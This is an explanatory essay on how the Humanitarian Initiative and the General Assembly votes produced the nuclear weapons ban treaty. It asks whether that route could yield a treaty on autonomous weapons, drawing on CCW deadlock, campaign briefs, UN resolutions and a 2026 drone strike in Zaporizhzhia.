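# The Humanitarian Initiative on nuclear weapons as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons

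## What was the Humanitarian Initiative, and how did it lead to a treaty?

The Humanitarian Initiative was a diplomatic effort from 2012 to 2015 in which a growing group of governments tried to make the human consequences of nuclear weapons the starting point for disarmament. They issued a series of joint statements and held three conferences, in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna. The effort led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states adopted at the United Nations in July 2017 with no nuclear-armed state taking part. Campaigners and some governments now want to repeat this process for autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets from sensor data without further human action. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a single state can block a decision. The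 CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, and its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiaries.

The obstacle is the consensus rule. A 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defined consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". States that stay silent are counted as agreeing, and a single objection can block any decision, including one about procedure. In March 2022 Russia, whose delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions, refused to adopt the agenda of a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. The other states lost two of their five days and spent the remaining three in informal talks.

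### Landmines and cluster munitions

Twice before, states that could not get what they wanted from the CCW had negotiated elsewhere. In the mid-1990s UN agencies, the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines were calling for a total ban on antipersonnel mines. In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed only on an amended protocol that fell far short of a total ban. That October Canada hosted the states that favoured a ban at a meeting in Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return at the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. They worked on the text at several meetings, negotiated the final version in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December. This kind of negotiation, which willing states run themselves outside the UN, is known as an independent process.

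The organisers limited full participation in the Oslo talks to governments that had signed a declaration committing them to conclude a ban treaty by the end of the year. Others could attend as observers. Full participants could settle disputed points by a two-thirds vote.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, followed the same route ten years later. In 2006, months after Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon, several states at a CCW review conference opposed a proposal to negotiate a protocol on them. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start its own talks. Forty-six states endorsed their aim in February 2007, and 107 adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. As before, the rules allowed a two-thirds vote, but Human Rights Watch records that nobody had to call one. China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty.

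Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Harvard and Human Rights Watch who took part in the cluster munition and TPNW negotiations, places the landmine and cluster munition treaties in a tradition called humanitarian disarmament. Whereas traditional disarmament aims mainly to protect the security of states, humanitarian disarmament aims to prevent and remedy human suffering. Both treaties therefore combine a ban with duties to clear contaminated land and help victims. Austria, Mexico and Norway belonged to the core groups of governments behind both treaties and later hosted the nuclear conferences.

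### A sentence and the statements built on it

Talks on nuclear disarmament had also stalled. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and obliges its parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The parties review progress every five years and make decisions by consensus. By 2010, many states without nuclear weapons had lost patience with the pace of disarmament.

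The debate over nuclear weapons began to change with the Red Cross. In *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, a speech to Geneva's diplomats on 20 April 2010, Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argued that the debate could not rest on military doctrine and power politics alone. He said that the ICRC had reviewed its own capacity, and that of other agencies, to help the victims of a nuclear attack, and had found very little capacity at the international level and no realistic, coordinated plan. Kellenberger also found it difficult to see how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with the laws of war, and he called for a treaty to prohibit and eliminate them.

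A month later the NPT's members agreed on a final document that expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Switzerland and Norway had worked that language into the document, according to the online course unit *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*. Because the document passed by consensus, the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted it too, and supporters of the Humanitarian Initiative could later present their work as building on language those states had already agreed to.

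Sixteen states made the first joint statement on the subject in May 2012. Eighty joined a similar one in April 2013, 125 that October, 155 in October 2014 and 159 in April 2015. The central claim was that nuclear weapons must never be used again "under any circumstances". That phrase was awkward for allies of the United States, whose defence rests on an American promise to use nuclear weapons for them if necessary. Australia therefore organised a rival statement. The NPT Briefing Book's *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reprints the 2015 versions of both. Austria's statement for the 159 ruled out any use, while Australia and 25 other states declared that "nuclear war must never occur" and added that elimination was possible only by engaging the states that possess the weapons. Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan joined both statements.

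The initiative was less spontaneous than its name may suggest. Borrie, Spies and Wan, who worked in the UN's disarmament office and research institute, mention a meeting of experts that a Norwegian think tank hosted in Amersham, England, in September 2011. Several of those present later helped to start the conferences. Minor (2016), in *Changing the discourse on nuclear weapons*, also describes the effort's humanitarian disarmament logic as deliberate.

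### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

None of the three conferences had a mandate to negotiate. Each ended with a summary that the host government issued on its own authority and that no other state had to accept. This made it easy for states to attend and left opponents no agreed text to block, but it also meant that the conclusions did not commit any state to anything.

Norway held the first conference in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. It drew 127 states, including India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but are not parties to the NPT. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states jointly decided not to attend, saying that the meeting would divert attention from the practical, step-by-step approach that they credited with past reductions. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, tried to address this concern in *Opening Statement at Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), where he told delegates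 that the conference was no substitute for the established forums and that its purpose was a discussion based on facts.

At the first meeting, specialists in physics, medicine and disaster response described what a detonation does to people in the first hours and days. Others discussed the longer effects on economies, development and the environment, and a final session covered how relief organisations would cope. In *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Eide concluded that no state or international body was likely to be able to deal adequately with the immediate emergency, and that it might be impossible to build that capacity even if governments tried. The rest of the initiative built on this finding. Governments could accept it whatever their alliances, because it did not depend on a view about deterrence. Eide drew no further conclusions and welcomed Mexico's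 offer to hold a second meeting.

Mexico hosted 146 states in Nayarit on 13 and 14 February 2014. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states stayed away again, although the United States and Britain reportedly considered attending until the last minute. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki took part. The main new evidence came from Chatham House, a London policy institute, whose researchers presented work on past occasions when states had come close to using nuclear weapons through error or misjudgement. In one, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. The Oslo conference had dealt with the effects of a nuclear detonation, and these cases added evidence about how likely one was, and therefore about whether deterrence is as safe as its defenders suppose.

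The Mexican chair, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, went much further than Eide. In the Nayarit Conference's *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), he argued that, in the past, states had eliminated weapons only after outlawing them. He called for a diplomatic process with a fixed timeframe, leading to a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol. He called Nayarit "a point of no return". This was his own opinion, and far from everyone in the room shared it. On the day the conference closed, Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, published an article titled "We Must Engage, not Enrage Nuclear Countries".

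Austria's conference in Vienna, on 8 and 9 December 2014, was the largest of the three, with delegations from 158 states (Reif, *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet*, 2015). The United States and Britain came for the first time. France and Russia did not attend, and a Chinese official attended unofficially, as an academic. The American delegation said it had come to listen. In a statement reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, it also said the United States would not support a ban, a nuclear weapons convention or a fixed timetable for elimination, and cited an 85 per cent cut in the American stockpile since 1967 as proof that gradual steps worked.

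The Vienna conference brought the different kinds of evidence together. Setsuko Thurlow, who had survived the bombing of Hiroshima as a schoolgirl, testified, as did people harmed by nuclear tests. The journalist Eric Schlosser spoke about accidents with nuclear weapons. Modellers used historical weather patterns to simulate one 200-kiloton explosion, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, at a military base in Europe. In the simulation, fallout spread over large parts of the continent within a few days. Lawyers reviewed the existing rules and found no comprehensive norm that prohibits possessing, transferring, producing and using nuclear weapons.

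*Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), the summary Austria issued under its "sole responsibility", records that many delegations supported negotiating a new instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons, while "a number" preferred the step-by-step approach. The campaign group Article 36, in *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons* (2014), counted 44 states that called for a prohibition at the meeting, a little over a quarter of those present. After three conferences, the humanitarian argument had very wide support, but far fewer states backed a ban.

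### The Humanitarian Pledge

After reading out the summary, Austria dealt with this gap by reading a second document, the Austrian Pledge, "solely in her national capacity" and without binding any other participant. In it Austria called on NPT members to find ways of closing the "legal gap" on banning and eliminating nuclear weapons, and promised to work with anyone willing to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright. For nuclear weapons there was only a 1996 advisory opinion, in which the International Court of Justice found their use generally contrary to the laws of war but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The Pledge was a short document that governments could sign, and it did not include a draft treaty or name a forum for negotiations.

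Austria presented the pledge alone at the Vienna conference, and other states signed over the following months. Human Rights Watch therefore cannot be right that 127 states signed it there. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the main coalition of campaigners, correctly writes that Austria launched the pledge in 2014 and that 127 states "subsequently endorsed" it. About 120 had done so by the middle of 2015. Reaching Critical Will notes in *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014* that the text became known as the Humanitarian Pledge in May 2015, as the list grew. Most of the 127 states joined during five months of lobbying that ended at yet another failed NPT conference, so the evidence presented in Vienna looks less like the direct cause than it would if they had all signed there.

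### From the NPT to the General Assembly

Austria submitted the Vienna results and the Pledge to the NPT review conference of April and May 2015, in which the nuclear-weapon states took part, as a working paper, *The Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The four-week conference failed on its last day, when objections from the United States, Britain and Canada blocked the draft final document. Their stated reason was its language on the Middle East, which was unrelated to the Humanitarian Initiative.

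The next steps took place in the UN General Assembly or in bodies it created, where states can vote. Late in 2015, 138 states voted to set up a working group, open to every UN member, on legal measures for a world without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted it. In August 2016 Australia objected to adopting the group's report without a vote, so the group adopted it by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. The report recommended negotiations in 2017 on a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons.

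Two votes on that recommendation followed, and accounts often confuse them. On 27 October 2016 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft resolution by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 71/258 on 23 December, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's history gives the committee's figure of 123. Japan voted against the draft in committee, as did Norway, which had started the conferences before a change of government in late 2013.

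Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the negotiations, which took place in New York for a week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies stayed away; the Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. Campaigners and the ICRC could speak in open sessions but had to leave when delegates negotiated the final text. The talks were very short for a disarmament treaty. An Austrian ambassador quoted by Human Rights Watch attributed their speed partly to the "high unity of purpose among the negotiating States". The absence of the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies must have contributed a good deal to that unity.

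As Borrie and colleagues note, the resolution had placed the conference under the General Assembly's rules of procedure. Those rules required a two-thirds majority of states present and voting for decisions of substance, and did not count abstentions as votes. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The treaty needed 82 of the 123 votes, so it passed. Under the consensus rule, the Dutch objection alone would have defeated it.

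The treaty would still have passed if all 38 states that opposed the resolution in committee had come to New York and voted no. The count would have been 122 to 39, with 108 votes needed. But this comparison ignores how a voting rule shapes the text that reaches the vote. If delegates had needed Dutch consent, they would have written a different and presumably weaker treaty, and the Netherlands might not have blocked it.

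Under Article 1 of the TPNW, parties may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. They also may not transfer or receive them, use or threaten to use them, host another country's weapons on their territory, or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. Further articles, modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties, cover helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land. The nuclear-armed states were absent from the negotiations, but the treaty gives them two ways to join. A state can destroy its arsenal and then join, or it can join first, take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them on an agreed schedule. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

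### The two parts of the model

People who call this history a model mean two things, and either can happen without the other. The first is holding conferences where doctors, relief workers, scientists and survivors present evidence. These conferences have no power to decide anything, but they change what governments argue about. The second is moving the issue to a body that decides by vote, so that opponents can't block the other governments.

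The 2015 NPT conference had the findings of all three meetings before it, but states could still veto an agreement, and the conference collapsed over the Middle East. Nor did the evidence always turn sympathy into support for a ban. Norway and Japan joined the 159-state statement in 2015 but voted against negotiations the next year. A majority was not enough by itself either. The General Assembly had voted every year since 1996 for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention, but none began because the plan assumed that the nuclear-armed states would take part. Between 2013 and 2016, more than a hundred governments became willing to start without them. The conferences probably contributed to this change by giving states without nuclear weapons a stake of their own in the subject. It is harder to establish how much they helped, and Borrie and colleagues caution against crediting too much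 to networks of campaigners.

The voting body can also take more than one form. In *Banning Nuclear Weapons* (April 2014), the campaigner Rebecca Johnson called for a process "open to all and blockable by none". The landmine and cluster munition talks were not fully open, because a government had to endorse the goal before it could negotiate. The General Assembly process met both conditions. Any UN member could take part, argue and vote no, but none could block the result. The nuclear-armed states chose not to take part.

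## How have campaigners and governments applied it to autonomous weapons?

The fullest case for repeating these processes is in a 2022 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Docherty, its lead author, attributes the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties to a common purpose, voting, deadlines and broad participation, all of which she finds missing in the CCW.

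### What the CCW lacked

The most basic problem was the lack of a common purpose. Most CCW members wanted binding rules, a few military powers preferred manuals or codes of practice, and Russia opposed new rules of any kind. At a meeting in July 2022, Russian diplomats praised the weapons, saying they could not "panic" as humans do. Cuba replied that a tendency to panic might be a good thing, and Panama objected that the forum was no place to promote arms. Docherty wants governments to agree on the aim before they negotiate. The organisers of the landmine and cluster munition talks asked states to sign a declaration of the aim, and the General Assembly set the aim for the nuclear weapons talks in the resolution that opened them. Delegates to those talks could then spend their time on the details.

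Docherty argues that although every state in a consensus forum has the same right to block a decision, small states risk much more by using it than great powers do, because they may alienate an ally they depend on. The possibility of a vote also gives delegates a reason to compromise, even if nobody calls one, because they know they could lose.

Deadlines are meant to keep negotiations from dragging on. The three treaties took between seven and 15 months from launch to adoption. The CCW had set no deadline for its discussions of autonomous weapons, and in July 2022 its experts could not agree on how long to meet the following year. Most supported a German proposal for 20 days, but Russia and a few others objected, and the group put off the choice between 10 and 20 days until November.

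Broad participation was also under threat. At the same July meeting, Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, and interrupted one of them. Austria, the United States and others defended the speaker, and the chair let it continue. Docherty admits that the nuclear treaty is a poor model for participation. She calls the exclusion of campaigners and the ICRC from the closing TPNW talks "a serious omission", and warns that any General Assembly process that followed the same pattern would have the same fault. In the cluster munition talks, campaigners had nearly the same standing as governments, although they could not formally propose wording or adopt the treaty.

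Two of the four features conflict, because a government that must endorse a treaty before it can help to write it is not included in any ordinary sense. Also, all three cases in the evidence are successes, so they don't show whether a process with all four features might still fail.

In the report, Docherty also responds to governments that want a treaty but hesitate to leave the CCW. Some had said privately that leaving would look like bad faith, since states had submitted three new proposals there in March 2022. Docherty points out that only one of the three was for binding rules, and that in 2019 CCW members had called the convention only "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others. She cites membership figures in reply to those who doubt the standing of a treaty made outside the UN. In 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 parties and the cluster munitions convention 110, while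 the CCW had 126 and its individual protocols between 96 and 119. The landmine treaty's membership is impressive, but the cluster munitions convention has no more parties than an ordinary CCW protocol.

### Lessons from the nuclear treaty alone

The disarmament group Mines Action Canada drew its lessons from the TPNW alone. Above all, it argues that governments should prohibit a weapon before anyone uses it. Almost 72 years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the adoption of the treaty. In that time nine more states built nuclear weapons, and the world's arsenals grew to more than 60,000 warheads before shrinking to about 15,000.

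This history shows that a late ban was hard to get, but an early one might not have been easy either. The UN's first resolution, in 1946, supported nuclear disarmament when only the United States had the bomb, and no ban followed. It may also be too late to act before autonomous weapons are first used. *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2022 briefing by Stop Killer Robots, cited reports that armed forces had used weapons with autonomous capabilities in Libya and Ukraine.

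Another lesson is that a humanitarian argument can bring more states into the debate. While the debate was about deterrence, the nuclear-weapon states and their allies could treat other states as bystanders. Mines Action Canada recalls that in 2016 Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly's First Committee, in informal remarks, that the states pressing for a ban did not have security concerns, unlike those opposing it. The humanitarian argument gave every government a reason to take part, because the effects of a nuclear explosion cross borders. Mines Action Canada expects a similar shift in the debate on autonomous weapons. It also sees colonial thinking in the assumption that only "we" will have these weapons and that "our" reasons for wanting them count for more.

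An autonomous weapon produces no fallout, so states without one need a different reason to regard it as their problem. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, suggested one at a New York forum in September 2026. He argued that the technology was becoming more accessible, so its impact would "extend beyond a few technologically advanced states", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, co-sponsored the event. Musa's argument is about proliferation, and it concerns national security at least as much as human suffering.

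Mines Action Canada also wants talks that are "open to all states and blockable by none". Johnson had used nearly the same words about nuclear weapons in 2014, and the main coalition against autonomous weapons has since adopted them.

### What Stop Killer Robots has asked for

The coalition Stop Killer Robots had over 250 member organisations in more than 70 countries in 2024. In its April 2025 policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, it calls for a treaty banning systems that target people and systems that do not allow meaningful human control, its term for the human judgement it wants to preserve over the use of force. Users of all other autonomous weapons would have to understand how they work and limit where and for how long they operate. The coalition has therefore borrowed the nuclear campaign's procedure more than its goal, since the TPNW forbids its parties to have any nuclear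 weapons.

The 2022 briefing offers governments two ways to get such a treaty. They can start an independent process, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or seek a mandate from the General Assembly, as they did for the TPNW and the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. The briefing uses landmines and cluster munitions to show that talks which stall in the CCW can continue elsewhere, and the TPNW mainly to show that the Assembly can open negotiations. The TPNW appears only once more, alongside the bans on chemical and biological weapons in a list of treaties that, according to the coalition, changed attitudes and attracted members over time.

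The 2025 brief does not mention the TPNW. It appeals to humanitarian disarmament in general and adds that states have sometimes pursued it through the General Assembly. The organisational link is closer than this wording suggests, since the brief's postal address is care of ICAN in Geneva.

The 2022 briefing listed preparatory steps for governments that were not ready to choose a route. These included private consultations, regional conferences and a joint statement in the First Committee declaring an intention to negotiate. Much of what governments did next resembles this list.

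### From Costa Rica to Vienna

In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly on behalf of 70 states. According to *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots' timeline of the campaign, this was the largest cross-regional group to have made a joint statement on the subject at the UN up to then.

Costa Rica held the first of the regional conferences on 23 and 24 February 2023. The conference's subject, the "social and humanitarian impact" of autonomous weapons, echoed the title of the nuclear meetings. At this first conference, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for "the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument, whereas Eide had ended the Oslo conference with a finding about emergency relief and no political demand.

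The Caribbean states met again in Trinidad and Tobago on 5 and 6 September 2023 and issued a more specific declaration. They promised to cooperate towards a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable autonomous weapons and those used against people, and regulate the rest. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. This gave the campaign a deadline, though no negotiating body had accepted it. Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025) lists further meetings in Manila that December and in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024, where West African states also called for binding rules.

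Austria, the host of the last nuclear conference, then held a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. Stop Killer Robots counted 144 states and nearly 1,000 delegates; Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* put the number of countries at 140. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called autonomous weapons "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. His comparison concerned the invention of the bomb more than the diplomacy that produced the TPNW. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, came closer to a diplomatic comparison when he cited the success of earlier international efforts on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cluster munitions. As in 2014, the meeting ended with a summary from the Austrian chair,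 which this time affirmed a commitment to new law.

Many of the same governments were involved. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria, four of the six states that had led the TPNW negotiations, co-sponsored the New York forum of September 2026. The effort has also attracted states that opposed or avoided the nuclear talks. Norway voted against opening them in 2016, but in Vienna its representative called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and a ban on those that operate entirely outside human control. Belgium stayed away from the TPNW negotiations, as did most NATO members, but co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

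### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others in a report. The First Committee had approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, and CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India and Mali among the opponents.

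A second resolution passed the committee by 161 to 3 in November 2024. The full Assembly adopted it the following month with 166 in favour, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. It mandated two days of informal consultations in New York, held on 12 and 13 May 2025. States outside the CCW could take part on equal terms, and the programme covered security, technology and ethics as well as law. Ninety-six states attended, far fewer than in Vienna a year earlier.

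The third resolution, which Austria and 30 other states proposed, passed the committee by 156 to 5 in November 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the final vote on 1 December as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026 another resolution won 163 votes in committee, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

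All these majorities are far larger than the 113 votes that opened the nuclear negotiations, but a government gives up very little by voting for a report or a two-day discussion. Stop Killer Robots complained in 2024 that a few heavily armed states had secured changes that greatly reduced the scope of that year's text. Its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) says it was "extremely disappointing" that the third resolution neither opened negotiations nor mandated more consultations. The resolution encouraged "further exchanges" without specifying their form, and called on the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation".

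| Stage | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Forum stalled by consensus | NPT review conferences | CCW, since 2014 |
| Joint statements | 16 states in 2012, 159 by 2015 | 70 states in 2022 |
| Conferences | Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna, 2013–2014 | Regional meetings from 2023; Vienna, 2024 |
| Political commitment | Humanitarian Pledge, 127 states | Regional declarations from 2023; over 70 states ready to negotiate in the CCW by 2026 |
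| General Assembly talks open to all UN members | Working group, 2016, which recommended negotiations | Informal consultations, 2025 |
| General Assembly vote to open negotiations | 113 to 35, December 2016 | None |
| Treaty | July 2017 | None |

The nuclear campaign took four years and seven months to get from its first joint statement to the vote that opened negotiations. The effort on autonomous weapons is not far behind in time, since a little over four years had passed between the 70-state statement and December 2026. But while the Assembly asked for more each time on nuclear weapons, on autonomous weapons it went from a report to a consultation and then referred the matter back to Geneva.

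Nobody knows how a vote to open negotiations would go. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 120 states in favour of a treaty in April 2025, about as many as voted in committee to negotiate a nuclear ban in 2016. But some of the states it counted may want a treaty only if the CCW produces it.

### Failure as a useful step

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* that deadlock in the CCW helps the campaign. She was writing after the CCW's review conference of December 2021 had agreed on little more than further discussion. In her view, campaigners went to the CCW to recruit other states rather than to persuade those that could block a treaty. Its conferences bring together the diplomats who work on inhumane weapons, so campaigners can befriend them, hear the counterarguments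 and look for a government willing to fund and host separate talks. When a few states block a popular proposal, she argues, they discredit themselves and give the rest a reason to leave. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns each moved to talks outside the CCW after a single failed review conference.

Carpenter ended by predicting that governments would meet again on a killer robot treaty within five years, and that "it won't be in Geneva", but they were meeting in Geneva again by March 2022. One thing missing, as Carpenter had recognized, was a state prepared to lead and finance a separate process as Canada and Norway had done. Austria has hosted a conference and sponsored resolutions, but it has not invited governments to negotiate.

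Her argument also requires the CCW to have failed more completely than it has. In 2023 its members told their expert group to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair developed a text that governments could revise from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW, and a year later more than 70 states supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Continued drafting makes blocking states harder to discredit and gives their opponents more to lose by walking out.

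Advocates of leaving the CCW also returned to it. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Advocacy briefing* (2026) called on the CCW's November review conference to mandate negotiations. Human Rights Watch did the same a few weeks later in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), four years after declaring that the CCW had run its course. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, made the same request at the New York forum, but added that Austria "stands ready to work with all states willing" to begin negotiating. Like the Austrian Pledge of 2014, the offer was open to anyone willing and named no forum. The review conference agreed to more talks without a firm commitment to binding rules. Afterwards, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue to another forum.

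## Are autonomous weapons enough like nuclear weapons for the approach to work?

Moving to another forum would avoid the veto. But the Humanitarian Initiative also had an argument that convinced most governments, and that argument may not carry over to autonomous weapons. In 2020 two German political scientists, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, warned that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied earlier campaigns too closely. They compared it with the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, not the nuclear treaty, but many of their observations are relevant to the nuclear comparison too.

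### Evidence of harm

Participants at the nuclear conferences heard from survivors and victims of nuclear tests, and saw models of what an explosion would do. For years, campaigners against autonomous weapons had nothing similar. Rosert and Sauer noted in 2020 that there were no pictures of victims and no data showing a global crisis. They also expected that autonomous weapons, which kill with the same blasts and bullets as other weapons, would never cause a distinctive type of injury the way landmines and blinding lasers do.

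In the best-documented case so far, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, including a 19-year-old student. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, operators had directed the drone to the station, and its software picked the exact target on the last stretch of the flight. The drone's makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a nearby building and did not reach them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

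Investigators had to infer that nobody was steering the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the newspaper's report, lists their reasons. The drone had no antenna and was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the module was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it navigated by and the code for the kinds of target it was meant to attack. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who represent one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that it made the hardware in the reporters' photographs, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

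Even if this reconstruction is right, it is hard to say how much autonomy contributed to the deaths. A person decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone missed. A remote pilot might have hit the same building, or might have flown around it and blown up the tanks, perhaps killing more people. To blame the software, someone would have to show that a human operator would have done less damage. Nobody at the nuclear conferences needed such a comparison to show that the bomb had killed people in Hiroshima.

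Campaigners have used the case anyway. In *The AI drone that killed on its own*, published on the website of the peace group PeaceQuest, Staples (2026) warned that nothing prevents the next such drone "from being trained on people". This fear is reasonable, but it is again a claim about the future.

The blinding laser ban shows that a campaign can succeed without many victims. Governments adopted it in October 1995 as a protocol to the CCW, before the weapons were in general use. The ICRC had prepared for this with four meetings between 1989 and 1991, at which experts discussed the technology and its medical, psychological and legal aspects. The nuclear conferences also relied partly on prediction, since the fallout model and the cases in which weapons were nearly used concerned explosions that had not happened. The laser campaign was helped by the fact that everyone could imagine going blind,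 whereas it is harder to imagine what is lost when software rather than a person picks the target.

### Whether autonomy could save lives

Governments disagree about how much harm autonomous weapons would do, whereas few people, even among defenders of deterrence, dispute what a nuclear explosion does to a city. Human Rights Watch records that Russia, India and the United States argued at the CCW in July 2022 that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to be more precise than human operators and therefore better at sparing civilians. Rosert and Sauer accept that technical progress might make autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war at least as well as remotely operated ones. The dispute continued in August 2026, when El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) noted that the ICRC vehemently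 opposes AI weapons without human involvement and that some experts consider such weapons safer.

Researchers would have to compare attacks by autonomous and remotely operated weapons in similar conditions to settle the matter. There can't be much data of this kind yet, because armed forces are only beginning to let software choose targets.

The Oslo conference, which produced a widely accepted finding about emergency relief, would be hard to repeat for autonomous weapons. A conference on whether these weapons kill more civilians would probably end in disagreement, and an answer that held for one weapon in 2026 might not hold for its successor.

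Defenders of blinding lasers had also called their weapon the humane option, since a blinded soldier is still alive. Opponents replied that the injury was cruel in itself because it was sudden and permanent, and no prosthesis could make up for it. The ban rests on the rule against causing unnecessary suffering, and it protects soldiers as much as anyone. Its supporters therefore didn't have to show that lasers endangered civilians.

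Rosert and Sauer recommend a similar reply for autonomous weapons. They argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill treats people as objects and violates human dignity. Better software would not answer this objection, because it does not depend on how accurate the machine is. Human Rights Watch also appeals to dignity, and adds that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, because it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing.

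A government can reject the dignity argument without disputing any fact, so the argument gives a conference less common ground than the finding about relief did. It also fits some attacks poorly. The attack in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, but the software was apparently looking for propane tanks and made no decision about people. If the wrong lies in a machine choosing to kill a human being, this attack may not have involved that wrong.

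### A function that almost any weapon can have

A nuclear warhead is a distinct object that inspectors can count and governments can dismantle. Rosert and Sauer describe autonomy as a function that engineers will soon be able to add to almost any weapon. The same system's autonomy may vary over time and between tasks. An autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remote-controlled one from the outside. Some existing weapons qualify as autonomous, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a target.

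This makes a ban difficult to word. A broad ban could cover air defence systems that have fired automatically for decades and that few armies would give up, while a narrow one would leave room for argument about nearly every new weapon. Even the Zaporizhzhia drone is ambiguous, because a person chose the target if it was the petrol station, but the software chose it if it was a propane tank. Its users could also claim they had limited it to one place, a short flight and one type of object, which are roughly the limits Stop Killer Robots would set for the autonomous weapons it is willing to allow.

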